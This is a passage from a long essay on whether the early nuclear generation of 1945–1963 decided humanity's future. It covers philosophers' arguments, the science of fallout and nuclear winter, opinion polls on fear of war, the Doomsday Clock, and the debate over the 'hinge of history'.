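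Kristol was right that extinction cannot undo an event. Anders's argument is more convincing as a claim about value. People do research, plant forests and found institutions partly for the sake of later generations, and much of that work loses its purpose if there are none.

Anders also tried to explain how decent people could prepare such a thing. He argued that human beings can now make far more than they can imagine or feel. A man can repent of killing one person, but he cannot feel a hundred thousand times as much remorse for killing a hundred thousand. The larger the deed, the less his feelings hold him back. Dividing the labour makes this worse, because each technician or officer does one small job conscientiously and nobody experiences the whole as his own act. Anders concluded that people had to train their moral imagination and have "the courage to be afraid".

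In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders denied that the bomb was a weapon. He argued that a weapon is a means to an end, and that a war with hydrogen bombs would destroy every end anyone could have in starting it. This is a good argument against fighting such a war but a weaker one against deterrence, in which a government wants the threat and hopes never to carry it out. Anders replied that nobody had ever made a thing solely to not use it, though he granted that a threat alone had sometimes been enough.

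His last argument was that the danger was permanent. Even if governments stopped testing and producing bombs and destroyed all the existing ones, people would still know how to make them. Disarmament could therefore bring only a respite, because humanity could always rebuild the bombs and would have to decide again every day not to use them.

Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist turned philosopher, reached a larger audience with a radio talk on the bomb in 1956 and a long book on it in 1958. *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019) describes his argument that the destruction of humanity had become possible and, if people went on as they were, likely. Jaspers thought treaties and international institutions were necessary, but that politicians who thought only of their own state would not keep to them. He believed humanity would survive only if individuals changed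 morally and took responsibility for mankind as a whole in the way they lived. Political change would have to grow out of this moral change.

Agamben (2023), in *Atomic Warfare and the End of Humanity*, notes that Jaspers considered Soviet totalitarian rule as deadly a danger as the bomb. The bomb threatened human life, while totalitarianism threatened the freedom that in Jaspers's view made life worth living. He was therefore unwilling to surrender for the sake of survival. The French writer Maurice Blanchot objected that Jaspers announced a wholly new situation but responded with moral advice that people had been hearing in vain for two thousand years. Jaspers's claim that only a moral transformation could prevent disaster also looks weaker than it did in 1958, because decades have passed without either the transformation or the war, though he could answer that the war may still come.

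### Whether fallout could have killed everyone

Writers of the 1950s often conflated three possible outcomes of war. A war might kill tens of millions of people, as the Second World War had, but leave most countries functioning. It might cause civilisation to collapse, with government, trade and industry breaking down across most of the world for generations, or it might cause human extinction.

Russell expected the deaths to come from fallout, and this can be roughly checked against the Bravo test. That 15-megaton explosion spread debris over 7,000 square miles. The American stockpile of 1955 totalled 2,880 megatons, or 192 Bravos, and at the same rate would cover 1.3 million square miles, about 2 per cent of the world's land. The stockpile of 1962 would cover 6 million square miles, about a tenth. These figures assume that every American bomb exploded on the ground and that no two areas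 of fallout overlapped, and they leave out the Soviet bombs, which were far fewer. Most of the land in the Southern Hemisphere would have been far from any target.

The finest dust spreads around the whole planet, but thinly. The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation puts the combined yield of all atmospheric tests at about 440 megatons. It estimates that the average dose from them peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. The American stockpile of 1962 held some thirty times as much explosive energy as all those tests, and a war would have released it all at once. Even a hundred times the 1963 dose would be only about five times the natural level, which would cause a great many cancers but would not come close to ending the species.

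### Smoke, cold and famine

Writers in the 1950s did not know about another way nuclear war could cause worldwide disaster. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires. The next year Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated what the smoke might do to the climate and called the result nuclear winter.

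The heat of the explosion sets fire to buildings over a wide area. If enough of a city burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, as they did at Hiroshima, and a column of hot air carries the smoke upwards. The smoke contains a lot of soot, which is black and absorbs sunlight. The soot then warms the air around it, and the air rises further, in some cases into the stratosphere.

Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly six to ten miles up, has no rain, so soot there can last for years and spread around the globe. The soot blocks sunlight, and the surface cools. Rainfall declines, frosts come in the growing season, and harvests fail even in countries that were not bombed.

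Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, who co-wrote the 1983 nuclear winter paper with four others, have led the modern research. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), Robock and two colleagues simulated a full war between the United States and Russia by adding 150 million tonnes of soot to the upper atmosphere of a climate model. The model's average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C, more than the difference between the last ice age and the present.

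Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and colleagues extended the calculation to food supplies in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022). They used models of crops and fisheries, assumed that international trade in food would stop, and estimated how many people each country could no longer feed two years after the war.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons exploded | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
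|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In all three cases hunger kills far more people than the bombs do. The estimates count people whom the remaining food could not support. The toll would be lower if survivors rationed food, ate the grain meant for animals and planted hardier crops, and higher if they fought over food or lost access to fuel and fertiliser.

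### The dispute over soot

All of these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which modellers dispute. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published a study of a war in which India and Pakistan explode a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs. Earlier work had assumed that about 5 million tonnes of soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. The Los Alamos group simulated in detail a fire based on a suburban part of Atlanta and found that no firestorm formed and most of the soot stayed low. Their climate model then showed little global cooling.

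Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that an Atlanta suburb holds much less to burn than the middle of an Indian or Pakistani city, and that Reisner's group had stopped the simulation after forty minutes, although such fires burn for hours. The Los Alamos group answered that more fuel does not give proportionately more high-altitude soot, partly because a dense fire runs short of air. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that the effect on climate depended on the amount of fuel. When there was little to burn, the smoke stayed low and rain soon removed it, but smoke from fires with a great deal of fuel rose high and cooled the climate for years.

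Evidence from real fires supports both sides. Sagan warned that smoke from the Kuwaiti oil wells that Iraqi troops set alight in 1991 might disturb the climate of much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian forest fires rose far into the stratosphere after the sun heated it. The heating effect is real, but nobody has measured how much soot a burning modern city would send up. The Los Alamos study also covered only a small war with small bombs, so it provides little evidence about a war with thousands of larger ones.

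In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a study that Congress had ordered. Its committee examined each stage from the choice of targets to the effects on society and found large uncertainties in all of them, including how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It called for better data on fires and systematic comparison of the models. That year, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that a worst-case nuclear war would cut world maize production by about 80 per cent. The United Nations has appointed a 21-member scientific panel to review the effects of nuclear war, and the panel is due to report in 2027.

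### The arsenals of 1955 and 1962

When Russell released the Manifesto, the war he described was not yet fully possible. The Soviet arsenal was still small, and the Soviets first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb only that November. But the American force could already kill on an enormous scale. In 1956 General Gavin told senators that an all-out American attack would kill several hundred million people, with the number depending on the wind.

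By 1962 a nuclear war could have killed even more people. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that in 1961 the military chiefs gave the White House estimates adding up to about 600 million dead from an American attack alone. That was about a fifth of everyone then alive. Most would have died in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, but the total included about 100 million people killed by fallout in allied Western Europe. The estimates left out deaths from fire and from any Soviet retaliation, and nobody making them knew about nuclear winter.

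A war in either year could therefore easily have killed tens of millions of people, and plausibly hundreds of millions. The Soviet Union and much of Europe would probably have collapsed. Whether the rest of the world would have collapsed too depends largely on the effects of soot, which are still unsettled. If Robock and Toon are right that a hundred small bombs on cities could damage harvests everywhere, the United States alone could have done that in 1955. By 1962 it had enough bombs to burn nearly every large city in the Communist world. If the Los Alamos results also hold for larger bombs, famine would have been worst in and around the countries at war.

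Either arsenal would be much less likely to cause extinction. Even in Xia's worst case, about a billion people survive, and Australia and New Zealand can still feed themselves. The climate would recover over a decade or so as the soot came down. Killing everyone would require the cold, the fallout and the breakdown of society to reach every island, fishing community and remote farm. No known mechanism makes that likely, but nobody can rule it out, since the models may leave something out, as everyone overlooked the smoke's effect on the climate before 1982.

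Russell's "quite likely" was therefore wrong on present evidence, while the Manifesto's "might quite possibly" was a defensible description of what scientists knew in 1955. The false-alarm reading is right about extinction, but that is not enough to support it. A war that killed a fifth of humanity, and perhaps starved far more, would still have been the worst event in history, and governments had ample reason to avoid it even if humanity would have survived.

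The difference between extinction and collapse matters most for the long-term future. Extinction would certainly have prevented any later generations. A collapse would probably have left hundreds of millions of people alive, with books, tools and farmland, and their descendants might have rebuilt within a few centuries, as Russell thought possible after the loss of the great cities. They might also have failed, or rebuilt something much worse. Anyone who claims that the whole human future was at stake in 1955 or 1962 therefore has to show that a collapse would have done permanent damage, which can't be determined from the physics of fallout or models of famine.

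## How public fear of nuclear war rose and faded, 1945–1963

The scientists and philosophers who warned of nuclear war wanted to alarm the public, and opinion polls give some idea of how far they succeeded. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, reports that from 1944 onwards American polling organisations asked people some 200 times whether they expected another world war. The answers followed international crises much more closely than the growth of the arsenals. Many people who thought war was likely worried surprisingly little about it.

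### The polls and their wording

The most useful survey series comes from Gallup, an American polling company, which asked whether "we are likely to get into another world war" in the next five years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) collects the results from 1950 to 1965. The table shows some of them beside the time on the Doomsday Clock.

| Date | Expecting world war within five years | Minutes to midnight | Events |
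|---|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | 3 | Chinese troops fighting in Korea |
| October 1953 | 56% | 2 | Soviet test of a fusion device in August |
| November 1957 | 34% | 2 | Soviet long-range missile and first satellite |
| August 1959 | 19% | 2 | Khrushchev about to visit the United States |
| July 1960 | 47% | 7 | Soviet Union has shot down an American U-2 spy plane |
| September 1961 | 53% | 7 | Berlin crisis |
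| April 1963 | 24% | 7 | Six months after the Cuban crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | 12 | American troops fighting in Vietnam |

The question did not mention nuclear weapons, but most people assumed they would be used. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reports that since 1946 between 63 and 79 per cent of Americans had believed that any major war would be nuclear.

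The answers depended heavily on the wording. When the Roper Poll in the mid-1940s offered the answer that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid" a big war, fewer people expected a war within 25 or 30 years than expected one within ten years when pollsters asked without that option. The 76 per cent figure from 1951 therefore does not mean that three-quarters of Americans were convinced war was coming. Large changes over time are more informative, because Gallup kept its question roughly the same.

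### 1945 to 1949: a danger for the government to worry about

In June and August 1946, before and after American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, researchers surveyed the public for a committee chaired by the sociologist Leonard Cottrell. Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin* that 98 per cent of people had heard of the atomic bomb and nearly all thought it immensely destructive. But when asked how worried they themselves were about it, half said they were not at all worried and only a quarter said they were worried.

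Eberhart found that most people who were not worried about the bomb already accepted that it was dangerous, whereas the scientists' book *One World or None* had assumed that people would worry once they understood the facts. Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason for not worrying such as the American monopoly or a future defence. Most of the others said they could do nothing about the bomb, they were too busy, or it was a job for the government. One man, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel, saw no reason to think about it.

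The public had absorbed only part of the scientists' argument. Only 2 percent thought other countries could never make the bomb, but well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence first, reasoning that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent protection from it. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for, while diplomats were debating whether to give it control of atomic energy.

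Scientists and editors were alarmed about the atomic bomb in 1945–1947, but the people they hoped to reach were much less so. When Gallup asked in October 1945 about the most important problem of the coming year, 42 per cent said jobs and 2 per cent said controlling the bomb. The share who told Gallup that the bomb's development was a good thing did fall, from 69 per cent in 1945 to 55 per cent in 1947, but it rose again to 59 per cent in 1949.

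### 1949 to 1953: Korea

Expectations of war rose with the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and the Communist victory in China in 1949, and rose again when the Korean War began in June 1950. They reached their highest recorded level in March 1951, a few months after China entered the war. That July, 26 per cent of those polled expected a world war within a year.

In the early 1950s, many Americans thought they would be safe in an atomic war. In a 1951 Gallup poll, 42 per cent said they would feel safe in their own community and half said they would feel unsafe. The share who felt unsafe was higher in large cities (56 per cent) than in rural areas (44 per cent). Fiske cites a survey from the early 1950s in which 68 per cent thought the armed forces could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. This was too optimistic about air defence, but the Soviet Union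 then had few bombs, and people in the countryside had good reason to feel safer than people in large cities.

The share of Gallup respondents who expected war within five years rose from 46 per cent in April 1953 to 56 per cent in October, after the Soviet thermonuclear test. This is the best evidence in the series that a new weapon made people expect war, but it is weak because Gallup changed the question's wording between the two polls.

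### The fallout years

After the Castle Bravo test of 1954, Americans had both a future nuclear war and the fallout from tests already under way to fear. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and how strontium-90, a fission product that collects in bones, appeared in wheat and milk in 1959. Films about giant ants and other mutants drew on the same fear. In *On the Beach*, a novel and then a film, fallout from a war slowly kills everyone on Earth. President Eisenhower's civil defence director complained to the Cabinet in December 1959 that the film left audiences feeling hopeless and so undermined efforts to prepare for an attack.

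The fear of fallout grew while the share of people who expected war fell, from 50 per cent in December 1954 to 19 per cent in August 1959. A single measure of "nuclear fear" would hide these opposite trends. Public opposition to testing tended to weaken when relations with the Soviet Union were tense and strengthen when they improved, probably because people were more willing to give up tests when they felt less need for new weapons. By late 1959, when testing was paused, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the pause to continue.

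Polls from the 1950s suggest that many Americans thought war was a serious danger but worried more about other things. In July 1954, 59 per cent of Americans told Gallup there was "much danger" of world war. That same summer, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed a survey of 6,500 people, and only 8 per cent were most worried about war and other world problems, according to The Harvard Crimson. In 1959, 64 per cent named war as the country's most urgent problem, though few expected it within five years. These answers are consistent, because a person can believe that nuclear war is the gravest problem facing the nation and still think it unlikely to happen soon and worry more about paying the rent.

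### Berlin and Cuba

Expectations of war rose again after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. In the summer of 1961, during the confrontation over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy told Americans on television that they urgently needed to prepare for nuclear war. His administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet, and by September 53 per cent of Americans expected a world war within five years.

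Fear of world war subsided before the more dangerous crisis, over Cuba, began in October 1962. In early June of that year, only 37 per cent of respondents saw much danger of world war, and 52 per cent saw "not much". No national poll asked during the crisis whether people expected war.

The best substitute comes from the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago, which had interviewed people in two small Illinois communities that spring. It interviewed 547 of them again between 27 October and 4 November. The share who had thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout" in the previous week had risen from 28 to 65 per cent. But only 11.5 per cent had changed anything they did because of Cuba, and about 4 per cent had done something for their safety. Measures of stress hardly changed, and the share who had thought about death fell from 37 to 29 per cent.

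Smith concludes that the public did not panic. The evidence supports this for those two communities, but nearly all the interviewing days came after the crisis ended on 28 October, which means many answers may reflect relief. Students at Harvard and the University of Michigan, who left some of the best-known accounts of terror, were also very different from residents of small Illinois towns.

In January 1963, 31 per cent of a national sample ranked "communism in the United States" first among eight listed issues. Danger of a world war came second with 24 per cent, followed by juvenile delinquency and education with 16 per cent each. Four in ten chose fallout shelters as the least important issue.

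### The Doomsday Clock as a record of expert alarm

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock for the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947 and put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, as she said, "it suited my eye". According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the hands first moved in 1949, to three minutes to midnight, after the Soviet atomic test. Rabinowitch, the editor, consulted colleagues but was solely responsible for every change until he died.

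In 1953, after the hydrogen bomb tests, Rabinowitch moved the clock's hands to two minutes to midnight. The magazine announced that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring midnight for Western civilisation. An editorial that year defended "scare propaganda". Rabinowitch was using the clock partly to change readers' minds, so it is not an independent measure of the danger. However, the scientists had good reasons to be frightened, and a warning intended to frighten people can still be accurate.

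Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, moved the Doomsday Clock back to seven minutes to midnight in January 1960, and the editorial suggested that the world might already have passed a turning point. The Bulletin now attributes the change to the superpowers' efforts to avoid a direct clash in regional conflicts such as Suez, and to new scientific cooperation, including the Pugwash conferences. The timing looks poor in hindsight, because the combined yield of the American stockpile peaked that year and the crises over Berlin and Cuba were still to come. The clock stayed at seven minutes through both crises and moved to twelve in 1963, after the test ban.

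The Doomsday Clock recorded one well-informed editor's view of the long-term direction of politics and weapons. It did not register short crises. Nobody calculated its settings from a probability of war, so two minutes to midnight did not mean that war was three and a half times as likely as at seven. Since 2007 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has also considered climate change and other technologies when setting the clock, so the current setting of 85 seconds is not directly comparable with those of the 1950s.

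Experts and the public were also alarmed at different times. From 1953 to 1959, the Doomsday Clock stood at its most alarming setting of the period, while the public's expectation of war fell by about two-thirds. Rabinowitch moved the hands back in 1960, shortly before public expectation of war rose.

### Why the fear faded

In January 1964, Rabinowitch wrote that the "acute concern" of a year earlier had not lasted. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came that spring, and it disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The share of Americans naming war as the most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965.

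Boyer offers five explanations:

- People thought the risk had fallen, because of the test ban and better relations with the Soviet Union.
- The danger became less immediate, as memories of Hiroshima dimmed and tests moved underground.
- Officials and the press promoted the benefits of nuclear power.
- Deterrence theory offered reassurance, and its technical language discouraged outsiders from joining the debate.
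- Vietnam and the radical student movement absorbed the energy of activists.

In April 1963, four months before governments signed the test ban, only 24 per cent of respondents expected war within five years, so the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis probably explains more of the drop in fear than the treaty does. The treaty better explains the collapse of the protest movement, because it removed the activists' most concrete complaint, that atmospheric tests had put radioactive material into children's milk. Underground tests gave parents much less reason to think about the bomb. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many campaigners were exhausted after a decade of effort.

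Vietnam and deterrence theory came too late to start the decline in public fear of nuclear war, though both could have kept attention to the danger low. The United States sharply escalated the war in Vietnam in February 1965, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave his best-known public account of deterrence in 1967. In 1969, when Gallup asked people for the two or three most important national problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

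Habituation to the danger is harder to date. Baruch predicted in December 1946 that familiarity would make the danger seem less threatening, and the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton later argued that people deaden their feelings to carry on with ordinary life, which he called "psychic numbing". Boyer objects that this cannot explain why concern rose at some times and fell at others. The polls support his objection, since the expectation of war nearly tripled between August 1959 and September 1961, when people had already lived with the bomb for over a decade.

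In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traced the images and myths that people attached to nuclear energy, and argued that some of the anxiety about bombs later shifted to nuclear power stations. Boyer, by contrast, thought that hopes for nuclear power had helped calm people. Both could be right about different years, since the enthusiasm for nuclear power in the mid-1960s came before the large protests against reactors.

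### Whether fear tracked danger

Both superpowers' nuclear stockpiles kept growing for years after 1963, even as public fear faded. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the earlier period included the long pause in testing. Engineers also learned to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile.

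Boyer grants that the decline in fear had "a certain rational basis". The danger of nuclear war depends on both its likelihood and the harm it would do. The arsenals determined much of the harm, but the likelihood depended largely on how governments behaved, and the two superpowers were behaving more cautiously. Mueller compared polls on expectations of war with a daily measure of hostile and conciliatory acts on the front page of *The New York Times*, and found that expectations of war rose with hostility and fell with conciliation. Newspapers were most people's best available evidence, but they could not report a secret missile deployment in Cuba or a false warning that officials kept to themselves.

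The share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose gradually from about 40 per cent in the 1950s to about 70 per cent by 1983. Fiske finds that over those decades Americans seldom worried about such a war and hardly ever acted on their beliefs.

People also began to expect war again before the protests returned. The share expecting a world war within five years rose from 24 per cent in 1963 to 34 per cent in 1965. In March 1966, 21 per cent expected one within a year, compared with 5 per cent in April 1963, though Gallup's wording differed slightly between the two polls. Pollsters then almost stopped asking whether people expected a war. The public was quiet in the mid-1960s more because it was paying less attention to nuclear weapons than because it believed peace was secure.

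By the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 per cent or more, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Relations between the superpowers were hostile again, and the world's nuclear stockpile was near its peak. By 1989 only 29 per cent put it that high, although the superpowers still had most of those warheads.

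## What it takes for a generation to be decisive

How frightened people are in a given year is not a reliable measure of how much that year matters, so neither the polls nor the Doomsday Clock can show whether the people of 1945–1963 decided humanity's future. Answering that question requires a definition of a decisive period that is precise enough to exclude some generations.

### Parfit's hinge and Ord's precipice

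Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought science was giving people ever greater power over the world and their successors. If people acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread to other planets.

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit's books asserted that we are, without arguing for it. Parfit did offer one argument in a 2015 talk, that a species confined to one planet could lose everything in a single disaster, such as a large asteroid impact. He added that nuclear war was probably not among the ways human history might soon end. Parfit's hinge also lasts for centuries, while the atomic scientists thought they had about five years. He could therefore be right about the hinge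 even if the generation of 1945 was not special within it.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, dates the start of the dangerous era to the first atomic test in July 1945, when in his view the threat from human action first exceeded the threat from nature (Ord, 2020). Walsh (2019) chooses the same date. Ord is concerned with existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia. His best guess is that humanity faced about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century, and that the existential risk in the twenty-first is about 1 in 6.

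The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a better date for the arrival of nuclear weapons than for the power to end the species. Some scientists had speculated that the test might ignite the atmosphere, a fear The Irish Times calls groundless, and a year later the United States still had only nine bombs. The mid-1950s, when thermonuclear weapons multiplied the yield of the American stockpile, are a better date for danger on the scale Ord describes. His estimates also place the early nuclear generation at the start of the dangerous era, before the risk was highest.

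### Four claims in one warning

When Einstein wrote in 1946 that mankind's destiny was being decided at that moment, he was making four claims at once:

- The danger was high.
- People then alive had the power to change it.
- The outcome would be irreversible.
- No other period compares.

Each condition can be true without the others. If an asteroid were approaching and nobody could deflect it, the danger would be extreme, but people's choices would make no difference. MacAskill says a period of high risk is only "of historical interest" if nobody can reduce the risk.

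The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, but the survivors' descendants recovered. Parfit illustrated why recovery matters by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Derek Parfit*. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and war.

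The early writers disagreed, apparently without noticing, about whether a single generation could decide the matter. Einstein thought the choice had to be made before other countries had the bomb. Anders thought people would have to choose again every day for as long as anyone knew how to build a bomb, in which case no single generation is decisive.

### Why a safer generation can matter more

Suppose one generation faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction and can cut it by a hundredth, to 9.9 per cent. Another faces a risk of only 1 per cent but can halve it, to 0.5 per cent. The second generation is five times as influential, because it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points rather than 0.1. In general, the reduction is the size of the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that people can remove. A high risk therefore raises the limit on what people can achieve, but does not determine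 how close to that limit they can get.

The comparison assumes that both generations have the same future at stake. Surviving one dangerous century would be worth much less if all later centuries were just as dangerous, but Parfit and Ord both expect the danger to pass.

For nuclear war, the calculation also needs the chance that a war would do permanent damage. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban crisis would have become a nuclear war at between 10 and 50 per cent, but warns against treating this as the chance of the end of humanity. He puts the risk that humanity's future would be permanently ruined at about 1 per cent for the whole twentieth century. Together, his figures imply that a war in 1962 had at most a 10 per cent chance of causing such ruin if the chance of war was 10 per cent, and at most a 2 per cent chance if it was 50 per cent.

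### MacAskill's definition and Mogensen's objections

For MacAskill, a time is more influential the more expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. Expected good is the average good across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential, even if they never tried.

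How influential a time is depends on what people know as well as on their opportunities. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a "pivotal" time but not an influential one. MacAskill also assesses influence for particular people at particular times, since a poor farmer today may lack the opportunities a government adviser has.

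He chose this definition to help people decide whether to give money away now or save it for later. At a return of 5 per cent a year, savings grow about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so spending them now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, raises three main objections to the definition. The first is that MacAskill is testing whether people today are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. That claim can be true only if humanity survives, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that survival was in doubt.

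Mogensen also asks whose beliefs determine the expected good. MacAskill says the probabilities should be ours, yet he ranks earlier people low because of what they did not know. One possible fix is to ask what people in the past would have done if they had tried to do the most good given their own beliefs, and then judge the results by what we know now.

Finally, the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a period's values as direct spending, and Rabinowitch's *Bulletin* did some of both.

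This last problem matters less for judging the past, because nobody still has to decide whether to save money for use in 1955. One can ask how much people then could have changed the chance of a permanent disaster, and separate what they believed at the time from what seems right in hindsight.

### A physicist, a voter and two leaders

In 1946 there were so few bombs that they posed almost no immediate danger of human extinction. The claim that physicists of the time were decisive rested on the fear of lock-in if governments failed to control the bomb in time. Oppenheimer and a few others had real power over the American plan, and in early 1946 a physicist could reasonably have thought it might work. Historians now know how determined Stalin was to have his own bomb, which makes the plan's success look much less likely. The physicists' influence was therefore large by the evidence of the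 time, but probably small in hindsight.

An American voter in 1955 lived with a much greater danger but had hardly any power over it, being one of tens of millions. The people who told pollsters in 1946 that they could do nothing about the bomb were nearly right about their individual influence. But voters together could choose leaders who would restrain the arms race, so a generation can be decisive even when almost no individual in it is.

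Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962 come closest to meeting the conditions. Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and even. According to Ord, Kennedy had agreed in advance that the United States would attack Cuba if a spy plane was shot down, but he called off the attack when it happened.

Both leaders had less control over events than their positions suggest. The Soviet general who had the plane shot down was disobeying Khrushchev. By Ord's account, the naval officer Vasili Arkhipov was aboard a submarine out of contact with Moscow that same day and refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo. The danger was high, and a few people had great power over it, but it is much less certain that the outcome would have been irreversible.

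### What each reading claims

On the false-alarm reading, the danger was never as great as the warnings implied, and on the continuing-risk reading, it still exists. The danger-averted reading is true only if a war would have been substantially more likely had people, including those who responded to the warnings, chosen differently.

| Reading | High danger | Power to change it | Irreversible outcome | No other period compares |
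|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Denies | Leaves open, but there was little danger to remove | Denies if the claim is about severity | Removes the main reason to believe it |
| Danger averted | Affirms | Affirms, and says people used it | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Continuing risk | Affirms | Affirms at most that people could lower the risk | Leaves open | Denies, since the danger recurs |

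The danger-averted and continuing-risk accounts can both be partly true. Kennedy and Khrushchev may have prevented a war in 1962 and still left their successors to face the same danger. Someone who thinks the world survived mainly by luck accepts that the danger was real but denies that choices made the difference. That position fits the continuing-risk account better.

None of the readings requires that a war would have ruined the future forever, so the warnings could have been right even if that generation was not decisive for the whole human future.

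### The odds against living at the hinge

MacAskill's main argument against the claim that we live at the hinge of history is that it would be an extraordinary coincidence. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. To raise that chance to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Statisticians call evidence decisive when this ratio is 100, and a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a ratio of about 3.

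He also finds the claim suspicious. If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards is dealt in perfect order, it is more likely that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, he thinks it more likely that the reasoning behind the claim has gone wrong.

Mogensen replies that the number of people still to come is uncertain, so one should average the chance over the possible numbers. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the starting probability is the average of 1/*N*, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that the 2.8 billion people alive in 1955 would be the last. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/2,800, or one in 28,000, to the starting probability.

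This means the probability is no longer astronomically small, but the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, leaving few later people to compete with. It is still very unlikely that one's own generation is among the most influential in a vast future.

Ord challenged the random draw in a comment on an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). An event that ends the future or permanently settles its course can happen only once. An early one rules out later ones, so earlier times should start with higher odds. After 2,000 centuries of human history without such an event, a standard rule for events that have not yet happened puts its chance in the next century at about 1 in 2,000. Counting lives instead of centuries raises this to about 1 in 20, because a large share of all the people who have ever lived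 are alive now.

MacAskill answered that the same rule would have given the first human even odds of being the strongest person ever. Ord conceded that his rule implies the decisive event should probably have happened already, but objected that MacAskill's approach would let someone almost rule out extinction in the next century without examining any of the dangers. That objection matters most for 1945–1963, because the long odds count against the claim that no other period compares, but we cannot infer from them that war was unlikely in 1962 or that Kennedy had no power to prevent it.

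### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's other argument is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. He would rather an educated European in 1600 had passed money on to people today than spent it trying to improve the distant future, because that person knew nothing of most risks to humanity and thought slavery was natural. He says the same, less firmly, of people in 1920 and 1970, who had not heard of nuclear winter. He expects later people to be more influential still, because knowledge should keep growing.

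If this is right, the early nuclear generation should have saved more of its resources for better-informed successors. But that is poor advice in a crisis, because people who expected a war within days could not wait twenty years for researchers to work out how smoke from such a war would affect the climate.

Carl Shulman, who researches risks to humanity's future, argued in reply to MacAskill's 2019 essay that 1960 was plausibly a much better time than the present for one more altruist to reduce such risks. Few people were working on them then, he reasoned, and founding a field achieves far more per person than slightly enlarging an established one. MacAskill accepted that he should have included such considerations.

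Mogensen doubts that there is a trend of rising influence, since MacAskill mostly compares the present with the past and says little about whether people in 1600 had more influence than people before them. Even a real trend might not favour waiting. It would give people no reason to prefer either investing or spending if the good they could do by each had risen equally fast.

### The belief as evidence

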